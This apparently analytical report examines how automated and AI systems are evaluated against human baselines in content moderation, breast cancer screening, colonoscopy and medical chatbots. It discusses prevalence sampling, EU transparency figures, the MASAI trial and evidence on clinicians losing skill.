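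Appeals have the same selection effects here as in Michigan, and in 2020 the opportunity to appeal also changed. YouTube expected more appeals and assigned extra resources to them. Facebook could not always offer them, and EFF found that Instagram recorded none in the second quarter. Instagram removed nearly as much alleged terrorist content in the second quarter as in the first, but restored only 70 pieces, down from 690. The drop in restorations is therefore not evidence that Instagram made fewer mistakes.

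By contrast, Facebook reported that restorations of alleged terrorist content rose from 199,200 to 533,000. They rose even though very few users could appeal, because the company was reversing removals on its own initiative. As in Michigan, appeals provide no evidence about violations that the platform missed.

### Sampling what people see

A better measure starts with what users see, whether or not anyone flagged it. Meta's *Prevalence* defines this measure as:

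prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated views of all content

Staff draw a random sample of views and decide whether the content in each breaks the rules. Because the sample doesn't depend on who moderated the content, a platform can compare prevalence before and after replacing its reviewers. The method also avoids the problem of selective labels that payment companies faced, since staff check content the platform left up as well as content it later removed.

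Counting views also gives more weight to content that reaches more people. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* points out that a video with 100 views in a full day may do less harm than one that reaches thousands of people in an hour.

Violations are rare, so the samples have to be large. Estimating a prevalence of 0.17 percent to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 650,000 randomly chosen views. Meta reduces the work for some violations by sampling more heavily where they are likely and then correcting for this in the estimate. Stripe weighted its released payments for the same reason.

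By this measure, removing nearly twice as many videos in 2020 brought no visible fall in viewers' exposure to violating ones. Google's *Transparency Report* estimates that violating videos received 0.16–0.18 percent of YouTube views in the last quarter of 2019, 0.17–0.20 percent in the first quarter of 2020, and 0.18–0.21 percent in the second.

The extra removals may have been mostly harmless videos, or harmful ones that few people would have seen. Alternatively, harmful uploads may have risen, and the extra removals kept exposure from rising with them. The data can't be used to tell these explanations apart because no comparable group of viewers used YouTube with the older settings. By summer the rate had fallen to 0.15–0.17 percent. YouTube was still bringing reviewers back in September, so their return can't explain most of the fall.

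Facebook can't provide even this comparison for several categories. It suspended its prevalence estimates for nudity and graphic violence in the second quarter of 2020 to concentrate on removing harmful content. Its first global estimate for hate speech, 0.10–0.11 percent of views, covers the third quarter, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

### Who labels the sample

Prevalence still depends on people's judgement of what breaks the rules. When violations are this rare, even careful labelling can distort the estimate. If the true rate is 0.17 percent and labellers wrongly mark one harmless view in 2,000 as violating, their mistakes add 0.05 percentage points to the estimate, nearly a third of the true rate. Meta sometimes has two people label the same content, with a third to settle disagreements, but this can't remove mistakes they share.

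The estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked. By that account, the estimate rose without any real change in what users saw.

Meta also announced that AI would help measure prevalence in its next reports, which could make it affordable to take larger samples more quickly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system of this kind. It draws a new sample every day, has a language model label it, and checks the labeling against a "gold set" of content whose correct labels are already known.

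But if similar models moderate the content and label the sample, they may miss the same things. A coded advertisement for drugs could get past the moderation system, appear in the sample and then count as harmless. Measured prevalence would then understate how much violating content the system misses. The gold set guards against this only if people keep adding new kinds of violation to it.

Outside checks on these measures are limited. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, called the company's statistical approach "thoroughly sensible", but Google had commissioned the review. Reuters' *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* (2021) reported that YouTube would not commit to an external audit of its figures.

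Prevalence also leaves out some of the harm. Meta's measure excludes private messages, YouTube's excludes spam and comments, and both count every violating view equally, whether the content shows nudity or encourages suicide. Neither measure covers harmless posts that a platform took down. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company now samples its removals to estimate precision, the share that were correct.

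### Meta's claims for its newer AI

When Meta announced the worldwide launch of its support assistant in March 2026, it also reported early tests of more advanced AI for content enforcement. Most of the results compare the AI with people or existing systems, but the comparisons differ.

| Claim | Baseline | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Found twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation | Meta's review teams | Whether both searched the same content |
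| Made mistakes at a rate more than 60 percent lower on that content | Meta's review teams | The teams' error rate and the definition of a mistake |
| Found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught | What existing teams had missed | False alarms, and scams that only the teams caught |
| Cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 percent | Earlier reports, apparently | Whether impersonators switched to other names |
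| Cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7 percent | Views without the system, apparently | The size and length of the test |

The AI may find twice as much sexual solicitation because it judges content better, or only because it looks at more of it. Reviewers have time to check only a small part of what users post, while software can scan nearly all of it. Which explanation is right matters because a platform could get the extra coverage by having software flag suspicious posts and people decide what to do about them.

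The total number of mistakes could also rise while the rate falls. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 harmless posts and wrongly remove 1 percent, or 100. An AI system with a 60 percent lower rate would wrongly remove 0.4 percent, but if it checked 100,000 harmless posts, that would be 400. Meta's claim would be true even though four times as many harmless posts were removed. If Meta counts mistakes as a share of removals rather than of harmless posts checked, the total could easily have fallen.

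The figure of 5,000 scam attempts a day has a more basic weakness, which is that it counts only scams that people missed. Suppose two equally good reviewers each catch 80 percent of 1,000 scams, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each will catch about 160 that the other missed, and could report them as scams the other failed to find, though neither reviewer is better. The 5,000 figure shows that adding the AI helps, but it doesn't show that the AI could replace the teams.

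The number is also small compared with the scam ads Meta removed in 2025, which totaled over 159 million, or about 436,000 a day. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because scam ads are different from the attempts to steal login details in the test. The 7 percent fall in views of harmful ads is the claim closest to what users experienced, and it is much more modest than the others.

Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that before using an AI system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and requires it to perform better than current methods. If the experienced reviewers supply the correct answers, the AI can at best match them, so any advantage must be over ordinary reviewers or older software. Meta doesn't give error rates for either, or the number of posts in its tests. Even the experienced reviewers may disagree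 about some posts.

### Results since March

In November 2026, Meta said that on average its newer systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). In March it had claimed a much larger reduction in mistakes, more than 60 percent, for sexual solicitation. Meta probably chose some of its best results for the March announcement, though differences in how it ran the tests could also explain the gap.

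Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change was a "mess" and that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. The systems could still have improved on average if gains in English outweighed losses in other languages. According to the *Guardian* report, quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. If the humans in Meta's latest tests came from such teams, they may have had less time and support than reviewers had before the cuts, which would make them a contaminated baseline.

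The broader figures don't show a general decline in accuracy during the first half of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision of more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91 and 92 percent, respectively, by the end of June 2026. In June, Meta said AI was doing half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

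These figures are the best public evidence in Meta's favour, but they measure the precision of people and software together. Instagram's improvement could have come from either, or from fewer removals in difficult areas. The figures also end before the autumn, when employees made their complaints.

Most prevalence estimates stayed about the same. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta credits to language models. Graphic violence rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events. Both explanations may be right, but Meta hasn't published a comparison group for either. The nudity estimate also calls for caution because Meta had planned to start using AI in the measurement itself in this report.

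*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes restrictions that autumn on the protest coalition No Kings, the campaign of Brazil's President Lula and a Florida Senate candidate. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Such mistakes can do serious harm during an election, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate, because a wrongly removed campaign page attracts far more attention than an ordinary user's post.

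### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish information about their moderation, including what the European Commission summarises as the "accuracy and rate of error" of automated systems. The largest platforms must report every six months and break down accuracy by official EU language. Their first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025.

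*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for eight platforms. Besides precision, the figures include recall (the share of all violations that the software catches) and accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct).

| Platform, automated moderation | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
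| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, software that never removes anything is 99.9 percent accurate. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 percent even though its software misses almost half of the violations. YouTube's recall, the share of violations its software catches, is so low that the company probably calculates it differently from the others. The platforms may also have different definitions of a violation or a decision.

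Even with high precision, a platform this large can make many mistakes. Facebook reported that in those six months it took about 172 million actions in the EU on its own initiative under its terms of service. If 4 percent of them were wrong, that would be about 7 million mistakes.

The reports give the number of human moderators a platform has but not how often they are wrong, so readers can't compare their accuracy with that of automated moderation. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) links accuracy to automated moderation and covers human moderators under a separate heading for staffing.

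Facebook's automated precision of 96 percent in the EU is higher than its overall figure of about 91 percent worldwide, but this doesn't show that people make more mistakes than software. The two figures cover different countries and content, and people often get the hardest cases.

Trujillo and colleagues found that a separate EU database, in which platforms must explain each decision, often doesn't help to distinguish automated decisions from human ones. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, even though it had acted almost instantly.

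TikTok is openly replacing people with automated systems, which made 94.1 percent of its removals in the first half of 2026 without human review. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, also writes that the number of moderators covering the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. The human error rate from 2024 would be the natural baseline for judging this change. TikTok could still estimate it by having experts recheck a random sample of human decisions from that year, if it kept the content.

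Appeals can't fill the gap in the EU either. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The eight platforms logged 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025, so at that pace the reversals would be about 2 percent of the total. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved. The 2 percent is a share of all decisions, including millions that nobody challenged, whereas the 52 percent covers only disputes that a small number of people felt strongly enough to pursue.

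### How evaders respond

People who profit from banned content change it to get past moderation, so a test on last month's posts can overstate how well a system will work next month. Automated filters may be easier to probe, because a scammer can post 20 versions of an advertisement, see which survive and copy those. Human reviewers are less consistent, so each success is less useful to the scammer. But a platform can correct its software everywhere at once, as Meta did when it switched off the support assistant.

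One of Meta's arguments for AI is that drug sellers and scammers constantly change their tactics to evade detection, and its newer systems can adapt quickly to new code words and emoji. That may be true, but Meta hasn't published how long its systems take to recognise a new tactic, or how long its human reviewers took.

The available evidence mainly shows that people keep trying to get around moderation. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a high-volume advertising campaign that continued to target France and Germany, expanded to Hungary before an election there, and produced offshoots aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta also removed over 344,000 ads for apps that create fake nude images between November 2025 and January 2026. Some of these ads may have been new copies of ones it had already removed, in which case successful evasion would have increased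 the number of removals.

A fall in removals would be just as hard to interpret. If Meta's system went from catching 5,000 scam attempts a day to 1,000, the scammers might have given up or found a way around it. Regular samples of what users see could show which had happened, as long as the people labelling the samples recognise the new tricks.

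## Cancer screening: a recorded baseline, a randomised trial and doctors changed by the tool

Online platforms rarely publish how often their human moderators are wrong, but breast screening programmes can measure how often radiologists, the doctors who read the X-rays, miss a cancer. Cancer registries record which women turned out to have cancer after a radiologist had cleared them. Researchers have compared two generations of software with this human error rate, with very different results.

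### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The FDA approved it in 1998. These early tools are well over a decade older than the AI that screening programmes use now, so their record is poor evidence of what current systems can do.

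CAD looked promising in early tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that radiologists had not caught at screening. They identified the cancer in 42 percent of readings with CAD and 32 percent without it. With CAD, they also wanted to recall 24 percent of the healthy women, compared with 17 percent without it.

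A quarter of the women in that test had cancer. At an ordinary screening, only about five in 1,000 do, so nearly all of the software's marks are false alarms. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) consider the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit, one additional cancer found for every 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

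Clinics adopted CAD anyway, mostly after Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. US radiologists used it for less than 5 percent of screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74 percent of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

US registries recorded the results of 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that radiologists caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared.

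| Measure | 36 facilities that never used CAD | Seven adopters, before CAD | Seven adopters, after CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The facilities that adopted CAD did a fifth more biopsies but found almost no additional cancers. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Before CAD, the adopters raised fewer false alarms than the other 36 facilities, and afterwards they raised more. A drift back towards the average would not explain this change, because it would not have taken them past the average.

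Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 percent without. Specificity was almost the same, at 91.6 and 91.4 percent, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. The 107 radiologists who used CAD for only part of their work caught 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without. They may have paid less attention to areas that the software left unmarked.

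The study did not assign mammograms to CAD at random, and some clinics may have used it for the more difficult ones. The result for the 107 radiologists comes from a subgroup, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about it. US insurers were paying more than $400 million a year for CAD, and the study is strong evidence that it brought no large benefit. The evidence that CAD did harm is weaker.

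British researchers used a different baseline, two radiologists reading without CAD. They compared this with one radiologist using CAD in a randomised trial, and *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded in 2008 that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two without it. This is hard to reconcile with the US results, because if CAD adds nothing to one radiologist's reading, it can replace a second radiologist only if the second adds nothing either. The British radiologists may have made better use of CAD's marks, or the older US studies may have missed a small benefit.

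### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial of modern AI, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), also used two radiologists reading every scan as its baseline. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, much as CAD had done.

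The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

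| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That works out at about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two.

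The random assignment makes this much better evidence than the US studies of CAD. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial is evidence about radiologists working with AI and doesn't show what would happen if the software worked alone.

### Why interval cancers matter

Screening also has the problem of selective labels. Only the women whom radiologists recall have further tests, so here the hidden mistakes are the cancers missed in women they clear. A detection rate leaves these cancers out.

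Interval cancers reveal many of those misses, because a missed tumour often grows until the woman or her doctor notices it, but this takes time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an early safety check that the researchers published on 80,033 women. The check could show only that detection had not declined. The researchers had to wait until December 2025 for every participant to complete two years of follow-up.

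Some interval cancers grow quickly after a scan on which nobody could have seen them, so not every interval cancer is a mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists looked again at the scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17 percent of the cancers had plainly been missed, 41 percent had not been visible and the rest had shown faint signs. The count of interval cancers can also leave out slow-growing cancers that radiologists miss at one screening and find at the next.

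MASAI was a non-inferiority trial whose margin allowed an interval cancer rate up to 20 percent higher with AI. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the AI process narrowly met the non-inferiority criterion.

Some reports claimed more than this. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers, and ecancer's article said AI reduced them by 12 percent. A difference of 11 cancers between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

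The margin was also fairly wide. According to ecancer, radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers on the previous mammogram, or about 19 to 28 of the 93 in the group without AI. A 20 percent margin allows almost 19 additional interval cancers, which would raise the number of avoidable misses by two-thirds or more. Such a rise is unlikely in this trial because the AI group's radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening. But a later trial that reported only "non-inferior" with the same margin would deserve a closer look.

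### Is a higher detection rate always better?

Some of those 76 cancers might never have caused symptoms or death if nobody had found them. Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or other treatment that the woman did not need. Further tests can reveal a false positive but not an overdiagnosis, because the woman does have cancer. Estimates of how common overdiagnosis is in breast screening range from about 10 percent to more than 50 percent, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

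Researchers in the MASAI trial assigned women to the two groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. But doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. They found 76 more in the AI group at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, or 65 more in total. Part of that gap may be chance. The rest must be cancers that doctors would have found later, or never, without AI.

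Overdiagnosis also affects the comparison of sensitivity, which MASAI calculated by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. Every overdiagnosed cancer raises that figure. In the extreme case where all 76 additional cancers were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5 to 76.2 percent (262 out of 344), only slightly above the 73.8 percent without AI.

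The extreme case is unlikely. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) points out that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. This isn't conclusive, because small invasive tumours can still be slow-growing. The types of cancer detected provide stronger evidence. Overdiagnosis is a particular worry with carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread into the surrounding tissue. CAD had mainly increased detection of carcinoma in situ, whereas in MASAI sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though these numbers are small.

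The next screening rounds should help settle the question. If AI found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time, but the AI group's total will stay higher if many of the cancers it found were harmless.

### One reader, two readers or too few

Double reading by two radiologists is a demanding baseline, and not every country uses it. European guidelines recommend it and Germany's programme requires it, but in the United States one radiologist usually reads each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, even with double reading, Germany's programme detected only about 70 to 72 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

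Single US radiologists without CAD caught 87 percent of cancers in Lehman and colleagues' study, a higher share than in MASAI, but the two figures can't be used to rank the countries or to predict what AI would add in the United States. Lehman and colleagues followed the women for at most one year, compared with two in MASAI, so fewer missed cancers had time to appear. US radiologists also recalled about 9 percent of women, compared with about 2 percent in Sweden. Recalling four times as many women will catch more cancers, but it will also frighten many more healthy people.

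If a programme with one reader per scan adopted the Swedish process, its radiologists would have more work. They would do about 1.1 readings per scan instead of one, because the highest-scoring scans would get a second reader. The benefit might be larger than in Sweden, since one radiologist probably misses more cancers than two do. But MASAI had no group with a single reader and no AI, so the trial didn't measure that benefit. A clinic that only gave its one radiologist the AI's marks would be using a different process, closer to the one that had disappointing results with CAD.

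A programme short of radiologists has most to gain. Suppose its staff can do 100,000 readings a year, and MASAI's rates apply.

| Result in a year | Two readers without AI | MASAI's process |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 50,000 | 89,000 |
| Cancers found at screening | 250 | 570 |
| False positives | 700 | 1,340 |
| Interval cancers | 88 | 138 |

The number of interval cancers rises from 88 to 138 because the programme now screens 39,000 more women, although each screened woman's risk of one is lower. These additional women would otherwise not have been screened, and cancers in unscreened women don't count as interval cancers. Someone who compared only these totals would conclude that AI had made screening less safe, even though the programme had found more than twice as many cancers.

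The calculation is somewhat too favourable, because radiologists must also examine the women they recall, and about twice as many women would be recalled. It also assumes that the programme would have kept double reading. If the shortage would soon have forced it to use one reader, one reader is the right baseline. Places with no radiologist raise a separate question about care without any clinician.

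The trial's results apply most directly to the software and staff it used. All the sites were in Sweden and had one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The software has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with an older one. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send more of those cancers to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 percent of interval cancers.

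### When the tool changes the doctor

Future trials like MASAI may have a contaminated baseline. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI in breast screening, and radiologists who work with it every day may read mammograms differently when it is off.

The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools analyse the camera's picture and mark possible growths on the screen.

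Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the launch with those done without AI in the three months after it. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

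| Doctors | Colonoscopies | Share in which they found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the launch, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the launch, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the table contains three comparisons, each relevant to a different question.

A centre deciding whether to switch on its AI should compare how its doctors perform now with and without it. In that comparison, AI raised the rate by 2.9 points. Most randomised trials make the same comparison.

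For patients who come in when the system is down, the relevant comparison is between doctors before AI and the same doctors now working without it. These patients were worse off by 6 points.

Whether automation improved care depends on the remaining comparison, between doctors before AI and doctors now using it. The adenoma detection rate fell by 3.1 points between the two. A centre that looked only at the months after the launch would have credited AI with an improvement, even though its doctors found adenomas more often before they had it.

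Only the 6-point fall is statistically significant, so the other two differences could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the same effect has distorted earlier research. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 points. If the doctors in those trials had come to rely on AI, their results without it may have been unusually poor, and part of the 8.1-point gain would only make up for lost skill. The size of this distortion depends on how often the doctors used AI outside the control group. It should be smaller in trials that began before their doctors had used AI much.

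### Was it loss of skill?

The Polish comparison over time was not randomised, and the centres' workload changed in the same months. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the launch to 1,382 after it. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

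Patients after the launch were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the fall was about as large. Adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also saw several reasons not to blame AI alone.

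The results with AI on are a further reason for doubt. Different patients or busier doctors would have lowered the rate whether the AI was on or off, and both rates were below the earlier one. If these changes accounted for 3 of the 6 points, the doctors would have lost the other 3 to reliance on AI, and switching it on would have restored almost exactly that much. AI would then have made almost no difference to patients while it was working.

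A loss of skill is still plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI assisted them. Someone who gets used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less thoroughly when no marks appear. Three months may be long enough to change a habit like this, though it seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose an ability.

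The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies both before and after. The missing adenomas may therefore have been mostly less dangerous ones, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

### Later evidence from Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which doesn't require a laboratory test. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent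 with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

This is reassuring about lasting damage, but it does not contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A hospital that plans to keep using it could still have a problem whenever the system failed, because its doctors would be in the same situation as the Polish doctors.

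The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate effect. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all of them had gained months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. The trial left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

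Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study "a reassuring signal". But the study has the same weakness, because doctors can improve with practice over three years while also coming to rely on AI.

Together, these studies make a large, permanent loss of skill unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller loss that lasts as long as doctors use the tool. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would alternate between periods with and without AI in a random order. An easier way to check the Polish result would be to look at Polish centres that had no AI. If their detection rates also fell in early 2022, the suspended screening programme would be a better explanation than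 the software.

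## Medical AI where the alternative may be no care

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every woman's scan, with or without AI. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have no guarantee that a clinician will review their case. Without the chatbot, some would have seen a clinician, while others would have waited weeks for an appointment, searched the web or done nothing, so no single baseline applies to all of them.

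### The mix of alternatives

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone who uses a medical chatbot has a condition that needs prompt treatment. The chatbot gets 80 percent of them treated in time and fails the other 20 percent. Two services use this chatbot. Service A reaches 1,000 people, most of whom have a doctor. Service B reaches 1,000 people with a more even mix of alternatives.

| What users would otherwise have done | Treated in time without the chatbot | Change per 100 users | Service A | Service B |
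|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen a clinician | 90% | −10 | −85 (850 users) | −25 (250 users) |
| Waited for an appointment | 70% | +10 | +5 (50 users) | +25 (250 users) |
| Searched the web | 50% | +30 | +15 (50 users) | +75 (250 users) |
| Done nothing | 20% | +60 | +30 (50 users) | +150 (250 users) |
| Everyone | | | −35 | +225 |

The chatbot's error rate is the same in both services, but 35 fewer people get timely treatment in service A and 225 more do in service B. Even in service B, people who would have seen a clinician do worse. If the other three groups stay equal in size, the chatbot does more good than harm until about 77 percent of its users would otherwise have seen a clinician. A cheap service that starts with people who have no doctor could pass that point by drawing patients away from clinics, even if its software stays the same.

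The figure for web searchers may be too high. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised study in which people using chatbots to work through medical scenarios identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. Neither result was better than the control group's. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) gives a standard internet search as an example of the alternatives to chatbots. Chatbots working alone, however, could identify the conditions with 95 percent accuracy, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Newer models may be better at drawing out what a user has left unsaid. But if web searchers gain nothing, service A's loss grows to 50 people and service B's gain shrinks to 150.

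The kind of error matters too. A post by youcanknowthings, *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, describes a test in which OpenAI's health chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in half of the emergencies. That advice harms someone who would have gone straight to hospital, but not someone who would have stayed at home. If everybody followed the chatbot's advice, half of emergency patients would go to hospital promptly, which is an improvement only if fewer than half would have done so otherwise.

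### Studies with three different baselines

Researchers have tested medical AI against a waiting list, usual care and physicians. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waiting list.

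Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, tested AI Consult, which uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) and the later *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not.

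AMIE, a Google chatbot, asks patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) compares AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own primary care providers.

| Study | Baseline | Sample | Main result | Safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 210 adults | Symptoms improved more with Therabot for all three conditions, at four and eight weeks | Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 replies |
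| Penda, first study | Usual care | 39,579 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors; no significant difference in how patients felt | Seven safety reports with AI, five without |
| Penda, second study | Usual care | 9,691 patients | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without; no significant difference | 33 serious adverse events, none attributed to AI |
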